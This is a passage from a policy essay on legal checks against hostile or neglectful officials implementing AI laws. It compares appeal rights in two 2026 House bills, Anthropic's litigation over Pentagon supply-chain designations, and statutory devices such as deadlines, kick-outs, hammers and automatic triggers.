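At a hearing, the developer can see the evidence and respond to it. Courts usually rely on the agency's file rather than calling new witnesses, so without a hearing, the judge may read only the official's version of the facts.

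While the case is pending, the developer can ask for the order to be suspended. This is called a stay, or a preliminary injunction when a judge tells officials not to enforce the order until the case is over. The judge considers how likely the developer is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a suspension, how a suspension would affect others, and the public interest. If nobody can suspend the order, a hostile official can punish a company for as long as the lawsuit lasts, even if the order has no legal basis.

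Review by the court matters because a president cannot fire federal judges, while everyone who reviews an order inside an agency answers to the official who issued it or to that official's superiors.

If the developer wins, the court can cancel the order and forbid officials to repeat it. But the Administrative Procedure Act only allows relief "other than money damages", so the developer gets its product back but not its lost revenue. A hostile official can therefore lose the case and still have done the intended harm. Congress could require the Treasury to cover a developer's direct losses when a court finds that an order had no reasonable basis. This would help the developer but wouldn't do much to deter the official, because the money would be public.

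### Appeals under the two bills

The two House bills of July 2026 contain very different appeal provisions.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must officials warn the developer first? | Yes, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time | No |
| How does it appeal to the agency? | Apply within 10 days; hearing and decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days |
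| What if the secretary never answers? | The provisional order lapses after 45 days | The petition fails |
| Who has to prove the case? | The secretary, at the hearing | Not stated |
| What evidence does the developer see? | Everything the secretary relied on | Not stated |
| Does the order stand meanwhile? | Yes, unless a court suspends a final order | Yes, while the secretary considers the petition |
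| Which court, and when? | Federal district court in Washington, once there is a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| What must the developer show in court? | That the order is arbitrary or unlawful | Not stated |

The burden of proof matters for AI because the evidence will often be inconclusive. A high score on a biology test may mean that a model can help build a weapon, or only that it has learned textbook material. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary loses such a case at the hearing unless "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary also picks the hearing officer, and a hostile secretary should find it easy to persuade an employee. Once the dispute reaches court, the developer has to prove that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. The hearing is still useful because it puts the developer's evidence into the file that the judge will read.

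A secretary's failure to respond has opposite effects under the two bills. The Kill Switch Act treats five days without an answer as a refusal, so a careless secretary whose staff never open the petitions will reject them all without giving a reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can't issue a final order until the developer's hearing application has been decided. If the secretary ignores the application, the restriction therefore ends on day 45, so even a hostile secretary has a reason to hold the hearing.

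The Kill Switch Act gives companies better access to a court than the FRONTIER Act does. A company can go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as soon as it receives an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court may review or suspend a provisional order until there is a final one. If a developer applies for a hearing the day after it receives a provisional order, and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide and then immediately issues a final order, the developer can sue on day 31. The court then has until day 41 to set a timetable. If the secretary instead lets the provisional order lapse, there is never a final order, so no court reviews it. The June export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an equally arbitrary order under section 8 could end before a court was able to review it.

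Section 8's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. A claim that a particular order punishes a developer for its opinions does not clearly fit that wording. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had barred judicial review of constitutional claims without saying so clearly, so a judge might still hear the developer's claim, after some days of argument about whether the court had the power to do so. It would be simpler to let the district court review a provisional order after a week on two questions: whether the secretary has written evidence of a catastrophic risk, and whether the stated reason is a pretext.

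The faster route in the Kill Switch Act doesn't require the secretary to give the company reasons or evidence, although Congress must get a report on the determination. The D.C. Circuit would probably apply its usual test for arbitrary decisions, using whatever file the secretary chose to send.

Neither bill says much about people other than the developer. Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company can appeal an order to suspend particular accounts, so a newspaper that lost its account would have to rely on its AI supplier to appeal or find another legal ground of its own. The FRONTIER Act reserves the hearing for the developer but doesn't say who may sue over a final order, so a customer that could show real harm might be able to sue. Drafters could settle this by giving anyone named in an order the right to seek review.

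Secret evidence is the hardest of these issues. The FRONTIER Act promises the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. An official whose best evidence came from a spy would have to reveal it, leave it out and risk losing, or break the rule. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence. Drafters could give developers the same right and let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence on their behalf. British courts use a version of this, in which the lawyer usually can't discuss the secret material with the client. That is a poor substitute for a real defence, but a hostile official would at least have to show somebody the evidence.

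### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The litigation over the Pentagon's supply-chain designations tested most of these variables, because Anthropic challenged closely related actions in two courts and got opposite results. It had to file two cases, both on 9 March 2026, because the designations rested on different laws. Challenges under section 3252 of title 10 go to the ordinary federal courts, while challenges under the 2018 procurement law can go only to the D.C. Circuit, as that court explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

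On 26 March, 17 days after the filing, Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that she thought Anthropic was likely to win on its free speech, due process and administrative law claims. The government appealed within days, and the case continued in her court.

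Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo that an official had written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after delivery, which the government's lawyers had since backed away from. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found unlawful retaliation, a denial of due process and a breach of section 3252, and she also thought the designation arbitrary. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but ruled that it couldn't punish one.

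In Washington, Anthropic asked for a stay on 11 March, and the judges refused it on 8 April. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. The court sped up the case but still took until 25 September to decide it, 200 days after the petition.

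Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped some government users from doing what they wanted. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

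#### Why the results differed

Part of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 3252 is about sabotage by an adversary, while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American supplier with no hostile intent.

Deference probably explains more. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas and Rao doubted whether they could second-guess the defence secretary at all, and suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust were reason enough to see a risk. Lin gave the same two points little weight, because every large model is unpredictable and the government's distrust came from Anthropic's criticism. Her reading seems to me to protect better against a hostile implementer.

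If a risk shared by every model is enough to justify exclusion, a secretary can exclude any supplier that has caused offence. The majority's concern was also reasonable, because judges are badly placed to decide which software soldiers can rely on.

The courts also disagreed about notice. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice after the fact under the 2018 law's exception for urgent cases, while Lin saw no urgency that justified skipping advance notice. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received the formal determination on 19 March, ten days after going to court to challenge it.

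#### What the rulings changed

The California injunction protected most of Anthropic's business but couldn't restore its defence work, because the other designation stayed in force. After the April ruling, MeriTalk reported, military contractors still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The Pentagon had also ordered its own staff, on 6 March, to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September, so even a complete victory in the appeals court, which ruled more than three weeks later, would have come after the deadline.

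On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast.

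The main lesson for drafters is that one court should hear all challenges to the same action. If officials can invoke two statutes that are reviewed in different courts, a company has to win in both to overturn the action.

### Why export controls are harder to challenge

Anthropic would have had a weaker case against the export letter of June 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's export functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company therefore can't ask a court to cancel an export order just because the evidence is thin or the reasoning is bad. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi made that argument successfully in March 2021 against the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which was open to ordinary review. A federal judge blocked the Pentagon from listing Xiaomi, and the department dropped the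 listing two months later.

Despite the exemption, a developer can still bring a constitutional claim in court, such as one alleging retaliation for its speech. It can also argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside the powers Congress granted, but it must show a clear violation, not just a doubtful interpretation. The Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected an *ultra vires* claim from Changji Esquel, a textile company that the Commerce Department had put on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour.

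Lutnick's letter stretched the regulations, but the argument that a model's advice on cyberattacks counts as controlled technology might have defeated an *ultra vires* claim. A retaliation claim would have rested on circumstantial evidence. Anthropic could also have appealed within Commerce to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export bureau. He later defended the letter to Congress. Such an appeal doesn't suspend an order unless the under secretary agrees.

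Congress had understandable reasons for the exemption. Export decisions often involve foreign policy and intelligence, and a lawsuit over missile parts might finish long after the parts had left the country. These reasons are much weaker for an order that cuts Americans off from an American product. The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act would partly fix this problem by letting the developer challenge such an order in the district court in Washington.

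### Lessons from film censorship

American courts have dealt with a similar problem before, in cases about officials who license speech. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state agreed that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing system put too much of the burden on the exhibitor. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling had needed four months. The justices set three requirements for a system of this kind:

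- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law does not protect it.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief, for a fixed period, and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

These rules allow the film to be shown unless the censor acts, so they protect against a careless censor as well as a hostile one.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this line of cases to a system that requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. They conclude that a licensing scheme that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and that the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts might not require these safeguards if a scheme does not depend on what a model expresses. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen is partly about content,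 and Mark and Scher think a court could well treat it that way. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point.

Whether any of this binds Congress depends partly on the unsettled question of whether a model's weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly instruct machines, whereas programmers use source code to share ideas. Mark and Scher take a similar view of weights but think the law probably protects training algorithms and text that people use a model to produce. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous things they make possible. By contrast, another Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expression and have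 a strong claim to full protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends treating AI output as speech because otherwise the government would decide what AI may say.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks drafters should build the safeguards into any licensing system for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is good advice, because the safeguards give the system a better chance of surviving if courts decide that they are, and will still have restrained whoever ran it if courts decide that they aren't. Developers also have one protection that doesn't depend on that decision. Anthropic won its free speech claim in California because officials had punished the company for its own criticism, so the court didn't have to decide whether Claude was speaking.

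Neither July bill would meet the *Freedman* requirements if they applied. Both make the developer go to court, and the FRONTIER Act allows a 45-day restriction with no judge involved. But the requirements were designed for films, and forcing officials to win a lawsuit before they can stop a cyberattack would be a mistake. A more suitable version would let the order take effect at once but lapse unless the secretary defended it before a judge within, say, ten days, even if the developer filed nothing.

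### Companies that would rather not sue

The right to challenge an order protects only developers who are willing to use it. Anthropic got its models back in June by negotiating for 18 days, while its case in Washington was still open after eight months. Given that difference, a developer will usually negotiate, and an official who knows this can ask for things no statute would allow. Relations with the government matter even before a dispute starts, and few companies want to sue the people who will judge their next model. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which Anthropic had to explain Fable 5's safeguards before officials accepted its release.

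Letting parties other than the developer sue would help a little. A bad order also harms customers and contractors, and trade associations can speak for members who want to stay anonymous. CCIA, the computer industry's trade body, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the uncertainty the ruling created for other contractors. But only a party with a real injury can start a federal case, and none of these groups can easily challenge a private request that the developer has already accepted.

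Officials may also ignore the court. *the once and future fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that officials will work around or override AI rulings they find unacceptable. The Pentagon's second designation had much the same effect as working around the first injunction. However, officials issued it before the judge ruled, and it was lawful under the later decision in Washington. Open defiance would be riskier for officials, since the company's customers and Congress could point to a clear violation.

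### Whether review would delay urgent orders

Under both bills, filing an appeal does not suspend an order. The order stands until the secretary lifts it, a deadline passes or a judge intervenes. If an appeal did suspend it, there would be a serious danger that rich developers would use these rights to keep dangerous models online, as some people worry. The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April suggests that some judges will be reluctant to intervene when officials cite national security.

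The court's speed matters more if the order stays in force during the challenge. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful suspension costs a developer $10 million a day. A case that takes 200 days, as Anthropic's did in Washington, would cost the developer $2 billion. A 20-day case would cost $200 million, and a dangerous model would still stay offline until the judge ruled. Judges working that fast will make more mistakes about technical evidence, so it would be sensible to have them decide only a few narrow questions at first and leave the full case for later.

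Review could also cause delay because an honest official who expects a lawsuit may wait for better evidence when the existing evidence is good enough. Hearings take up staff too, and an agency with six experts can't easily spare three of them. The FRONTIER Act's lower standard for provisional orders gives officials less reason to wait, and the secretary can quickly reject repeated requests to lift an order if they contain nothing new.

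Advance notice is the only step that could let a developer defeat an order altogether. A company that expected a suspension could publish its model's weights during the notice period, and no order could recall them afterwards. The FRONTIER Act has an exception for imminent danger, and drafters should add another for cases where the secretary has evidence that the developer would use the notice to put the model beyond the order's reach.

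## What the law does when the implementer does nothing

The appeal rights in the two July bills apply only after an official issues an order. If an official never issues one, the developer has nothing to complain about, and the people at risk usually have no decision to challenge. An agency can neglect its job by never writing the rules a statute calls for, leaving complaints unanswered, or not pursuing violations it knows about.

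### Why courts rarely order enforcement

The presumption that courts can't review an agency's decision not to enforce comes from *Heckler v. Chaney*. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court refused to review that decision. It compared the agency to a prosecutor, who has to consider whether a case is winnable and worth scarce staff. It added that an agency isn't coercing anybody when it declines to act, so courts have less to protect people from.

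The argument about scarce staff is persuasive for an agency that oversees thousands of food and drug companies. It is weaker for an agency that oversees a handful of frontier AI developers, which can hardly claim it had no time to look into any of them. Drafters who want to override the presumption can use the statute in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) as a model. It told the labor secretary to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue on finding a probable violation. Because of those instructions, the Court allowed limited review, in which the secretary had to explain any refusal to sue in writing and a judge could examine the explanation. An AI statute could likewise require the agency to answer each incident report within 30 days and give reasons for any decision not to act.

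*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits lawsuits over other kinds of inaction. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". An environmental group sued the Bureau of Land Management under this provision for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that the bureau had to keep suitable for wilderness protection. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The bureau had to preserve the land but could choose how, so a judge could not order it to take any particular step.

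Under this test, courts could not enforce a general duty to oversee frontier AI, but they could usually enforce a duty to issue a particular rule by a particular date. They could not compel use of the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, because the commerce secretary "may" issue an order but never has to. If an auditor warns the secretary of an imminent catastrophe and the secretary ignores the warning, no court can order a suspension.

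Standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a real injury, is a further obstacle. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests. Someone who fears that an unexamined model will help with a cyberattack has an even more speculative injury until the attack happens.

### Deadlines and how often agencies miss them

The weakest remedy for neglect is a deadline with no penalty. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, R Street Institute, 2015) compared the dates Congress set for regulations between 1995 and 2014 with the dates on which agencies acted. Agencies met between 46% and 51% of the deadlines, depending on which kinds Atherley included, and missed more than 1,400. More than a third of the deadlines had too little information to judge, so the true rate could differ somewhat.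 But the count favored agencies, since it treated temporary rules as finished and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a date was vague.

*Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of rules with deadlines from 1995 to 2012, found that some required rules never appear. Legislators are partly to blame. Sant'Ambrogio (2012) lists the difficulty of choosing a suitable deadline in advance among the obstacles to congressional control of agencies. The average rulemaking takes one to two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), and Congress often allows less.

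The same report does find that agencies with a deadline finish a few months sooner, on average, than agencies without one. That helps with a careless agency, which may just need a reason to put one task ahead of another, but a hostile official can miss this kind of deadline without facing consequences.

### Adding a right to sue

A deadline is more effective if someone can sue to enforce it. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets "any person" sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to do something the act requires. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts set. That figure probably overstates what lawsuits achieve, because judges often set a date only after much of the work is done, and choose one that the agency has proposed or agreed to.

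Judges also disagree about what to do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, orders the agency to act. Other courts weigh the missed deadline against the agency's other work. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the FDA had missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on a generic drug, but it issued no order because moving one company to the front of the queue would have pushed others back. Sylvester (2024) favours the Tenth Circuit's approach. Drafters can resolve the question for their own statute by requiring judges to order action once the deadline has passed.

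Even then, a judge can set a new deadline for the rule but can't dictate what it contains. A hostile official can lose the case, use up the extra months, and then issue a rule that requires almost nothing.

### A way round the Labor Department

Drafters can also let people bypass an official who stays silent. A Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would do this for workers at AI companies by forbidding employers to retaliate against those who report security lapses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that existing laws protect private-sector workers mostly when they report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't yet illegal.

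A worker who lost a job for making such a report would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department gave no final decision within 180 days, and the worker hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. Lawyers call this a kick-out. A worker who won would get the job back, with double back pay. The department could therefore delay a case for six months, a long time to go without a salary, but it couldn't keep the case out of court.

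A hostile department might reject the complaint on day 179 in two badly reasoned pages. The essayist in Asterisk concedes this, but still thinks it is valuable to make the department take a position on the record. The bill gives workers more protection than that. It borrows its procedure from a 2000 law for airline workers, under which either side can object to the department's first findings within 30 days and demand a hearing. Once a worker objects, a quick dismissal isn't final, so day 180 will normally pass without a final decision and the worker can still go to court. To prevent this, the department would have to finish the investigation, the hearing and any internal appeal within 180 days.

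Workers without lawyers are more exposed. If a worker doesn't object within the 30 days, the dismissal becomes final and no court can review it. If the department did issue a final order in time, the worker would get only an appeal, with no jury, to judges who read the department's file.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers discrimination at work, avoids both problems. A worker must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but can sue if the commission rejects the complaint or does not act on it within 180 days, and the court decides the case afresh. If drafters copied this, a hostile department would gain nothing by rushing to reject a complaint.

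The whistleblower bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 its Republican sponsor, Chuck Grassley, and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Lawmakers were still fighting over the bill's contents on 12 November (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

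#### Whether people would abuse these lawsuits

Lawsuits over missed deadlines can let private groups set an agency's priorities. WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group, sued the Fish and Wildlife Service so often over endangered species that the agency negotiated a settlement and worked with the group on a plan for its future decisions. Atherley considers this a success because Congress got outsiders to do its oversight. A critic could fairly reply that a private group was deciding how the agency's biologists spent their time.

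Critics also suspect friendly agencies of inviting lawsuits so that they can settle on terms they couldn't defend in public. The Government Accountability Office looked into this in 2014 and found that settlements of deadline suits had preceded 9 of the EPA's 32 major rules over about five years. Those settlements set deadlines for the EPA to act but didn't dictate the content of its rules.

An AI company might sue a rival over a safety rule just to obtain its internal documents. Drafters can prevent this by letting outsiders sue the agency for missing a deadline, but not the developer for breaking a rule. A worker dismissed for poor performance might also claim to have warned about a danger. Under the whistleblower bill, the worker must have reasonably believed the warning, and the employer wins if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.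 Some weak claims will still proceed, and employers will settle a few to avoid the expense of a trial.

The kick-out has limited reach because it depends on someone like a dismissed worker, who knows about the injury and has an employer to sue. If an agency leaves an incident report unread, no particular person has a claim.

### The hazardous-waste hammer of 1984

The strongest device is what lawyers call a hammer, a consequence that Congress writes into the statute and that takes effect without a lawsuit if the agency misses its deadline. A hammer is meant to discourage inaction. The AI Kill Switch Act also sets a default consequence by treating silence as refusal, but that rule rewards the official for doing nothing.

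Congress wrote the best-known hammer provisions for the EPA, which it had good reason to distrust. In 1982 the agency suspended its ban on burying drums of liquid hazardous waste, then restored it within weeks after a public outcry. The agency's head, Anne Gorsuch Burford, resigned the next year in a scandal over its waste programme, and a jury convicted the programme's chief, Rita Lavelle, of perjury.

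The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 banned the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land, in stages. The bans on solvents and dioxins would begin in November 1986, and those on cyanides, strong acids and some other wastes in July 1987. Congress told the EPA to divide the remaining wastes into three batches, with dates in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. The EPA could avoid a total ban on a waste by setting a standard for treating it before burial.

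The law was more lenient about the 1988 and 1989 dates. If the EPA missed them, companies could keep burying the waste in better-built landfills, provided they certified that they had no practical alternative. That exception would end in May 1990, and nobody could then bury listed waste that still had no standard.

The EPA published its solvent and dioxin standards one day before the first ban took effect, and it also met the 1987 deadline. In 1988 and 1989 it set standards for only some of the wastes and left the others to the lenient fallback. It finished the rest on 8 May 1990, the day the total ban was due. The agency seems to have done as much as each hammer required. Much of the pressure probably came from industry, since companies that would normally prefer a slow regulator would have had nowhere to put their waste if the EPA failed to finish.

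A plain deadline elsewhere in the same law worked less well. Mastrodimos (2023) notes that the amendments set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA. One required standards for underground waste tanks by March 1985. The White House budget office delayed its review of the standards, and in January 1986 a judge had to rule that it couldn't hold them up past the date in the statute. A single comparison can't establish how much the hammers mattered, but both cases involved the same agency, law and president.

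#### Hasty rules and badly chosen defaults

A hammer may make officials finish on time by doing poor work. The Congressional Research Service finds some support for this concern, describing a case study in which hammers led an agency to neglect other duties, pass decisions down to junior staff and leave itself too little time for some scientific questions. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit sent the EPA's solvent standards back because the agency hadn't explained them properly. In 1992 it struck down parts of the 1990 waste rule that let companies dilute some wastes without dealing with their toxic constituents.

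These drawbacks are more serious when the default is harsher. An agency facing a total ban will publish almost anything to prevent it. If the default is a tolerable rule, officials can miss the deadline by a few months and do the work properly. The FDA did roughly this with food labels. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, its proposed rules would become final if it failed to finish within 24 months. It finished about two months late, in January 1993, and the proposals counted as final in the meantime.

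If a proposed rule becomes law automatically when the agency doesn't finalize it, a hostile official could publish an empty proposal and let it take effect without answering any comments. An empty rule issued just before the deadline would also stop an ordinary statutory hammer, which is a default that takes effect if the agency issues no rule in time. The statute therefore needs to list what a rule must contain before it can displace the default, and to restore the default if a court strikes the rule down.

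For AI, a ban would be the wrong default. If no developer could release a model until an agency had published safety tests, an official who wanted a moratorium, or wanted to hurt the whole industry, could block every release by doing nothing. Cutting the agency's budget until it acts would be no better, although Congress has withheld part of certain offices' funding until their agency issued a rule. A careless agency would lose staff it needed, and an official who opposed the programme might be glad to see it shrink. A moderate duty on developers is safer. It should be strict enough that they want the agency to replace it with a better-designed rule, but not so strict that they can't operate while they wait.

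### What the FRONTIER Act leaves empty

The FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write each of three sets of regulations, but provides no consequence for missing a deadline. One set would establish minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Another would govern the licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The last would define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to create new duties.

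All three need notice and comment, so the under secretary would have a quarter to half of the usual time for a rulemaking. The bill also doesn't set a date for appointing the under secretary. The table shows what would happen to developers' main duties if officials did nothing.

| Developer's duty | What officials must do first | Effect of official silence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Nothing, though minimum requirements are due by day 180 | Binds after a year, with risk thresholds of the developer's choosing |
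| Hire an outside auditor to check compliance with the framework | Nothing | Binds after a year |
| Publish a report on each new model | Nothing | Binds at once |
| Publish a report on each substantially modified model | Nothing, though criteria are due by day 180 | Binds at once, but developers interpret a vague definition |
| Hire an IVO | Write licensing rules and license an IVO | Never begins |
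| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Set up a reporting channel by day 180 | No way to comply |
| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours of an incident that threatens lives | Nothing | Binds at once |
| File a yearly disclosure statement | Prescribe a form and set a fee | Developers may be unable to comply |

If the implementer does nothing, most of the transparency duties still apply, but in a weaker form. An auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass every year. The minimum requirements are supposed to prevent this. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but section 4 of the bill, which sets out the fines, doesn't mention those requirements. A developer could argue that it may ignore them without penalty even after the under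 secretary has written them.

The IVO duty cannot take effect without the licensing rules, because it begins a year after the under secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. It applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A hostile under secretary could also write the rules on time and then reject every applicant. No independent body would then judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate, or refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, as the bill requires IVOs to do. An organisation that wanted to become an IVO could probably sue over missing rules, because it would lose business during the delay, but developers would have little reason to sue.

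The disclosure statement creates the opposite danger, that the under secretary's inaction could block a developer. Starting one year after enactment, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement in the form the under secretary prescribes and paying a fee. If the under secretary never prescribed a form, a court would probably accept a letter containing the required information, but a hostile attorney general could first seek an injunction against the developer. Adding a sentence to the law that makes such a letter sufficient would remove the problem.

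While these federal duties are pending, section 9 bars states from imposing their own transparency, auditing or incident reporting requirements on developers. It has no start date and no conditions, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. If federal officials then did nothing, the public could have less incident reporting than state laws provide now.

Drafters could build suitable statutory hammers from provisions already in the bill. If no IVO had a licence after 18 months, the law could require the largest developers to get the same assessment from an auditor who meets the independence test in section 4, which doesn't require a licence. Incident reports could go to the congressional committees that oversee Commerce until the reporting channel exists. If the limits on state law took effect only when the first IVO was ready to accept clients, developers who want a single national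 standard would have a strong reason to press a reluctant under secretary to license one.

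## Duties that switch on automatically

Unlike a statutory hammer, which takes effect on a date, an automatic trigger depends on an event or a measurement, such as a test result or the size of a training run. It brings a duty into force without anyone having to decide to. In principle, a careless official can't forget to start the duty, and a hostile one can't start it only for enemies. But most triggers in AI law still need somebody to interpret the event or choose the response, and an official who wants to stop the duty can do so at either point.

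### The five parts of a trigger

Under a hypothetical rule, an independent laboratory tests whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the model scores above 60%, the developer must limit its advanced biology features to vetted users until a corrected version scores below 50%. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the duty from repeatedly switching on and off when a model scores near 60%.

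An official who dislikes the rule has to disable only one of its parts.

| Part | In the example | How an unwilling official could disable it | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing measured | Score on a pathogen test | Swap in an easier test | Keep the old test in force until outside experts approve a new one |
| The measurer | An independent laboratory | Let its contract lapse | Let any of several qualified laboratories run the test at the developer's expense |
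| The threshold | 60% | Raise it to 95% | Limit how far and how often the agency may change it |
| The consequence | Vetted users only | Accept token vetting, or never fine anyone | Place the duty directly on the developer and let someone besides the agency enforce it |
| The off switch | A corrected version scores below 50% | Certify a correction that nobody has tested | Require the same test from a laboratory the agency doesn't choose |

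An official who controls these parts can also overreach. A hostile official could give one company a harder test, or refuse to accept that its corrected model had passed. Most of the defences in the table also guard against this, because they take the choice away from the official.

### Prompt corrective action in American banking

American bank regulation has used this kind of trigger since the early 1990s. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let failing lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of 72 cases. They had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks, which often left known problems unsolved.

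Congress responded that year with a system called prompt corrective action, which ties mandatory steps to a bank's capital. Capital is, roughly, the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), regulators sort banks into five categories using several ratios. A bank becomes undercapitalised if, for example, its total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and it must then produce a plan to rebuild its capital. Below 6%, it faces harsher restrictions. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days. This last step leaves room for human judgment, because the regulator may choose another course if the deposit insurer agrees and the regulator records its reasons.

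The system had its first severe test after 2007. GAO counted 569 banks that fell below the 8% line or an equivalent one between the start of 2006 and September 2010:

- 270 failed, and every one of them caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund.
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks at the end of the period.
- 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund.
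- 30 were open and off both lists.

Another 25 banks failed without triggering the process. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% at those that hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process had cut losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

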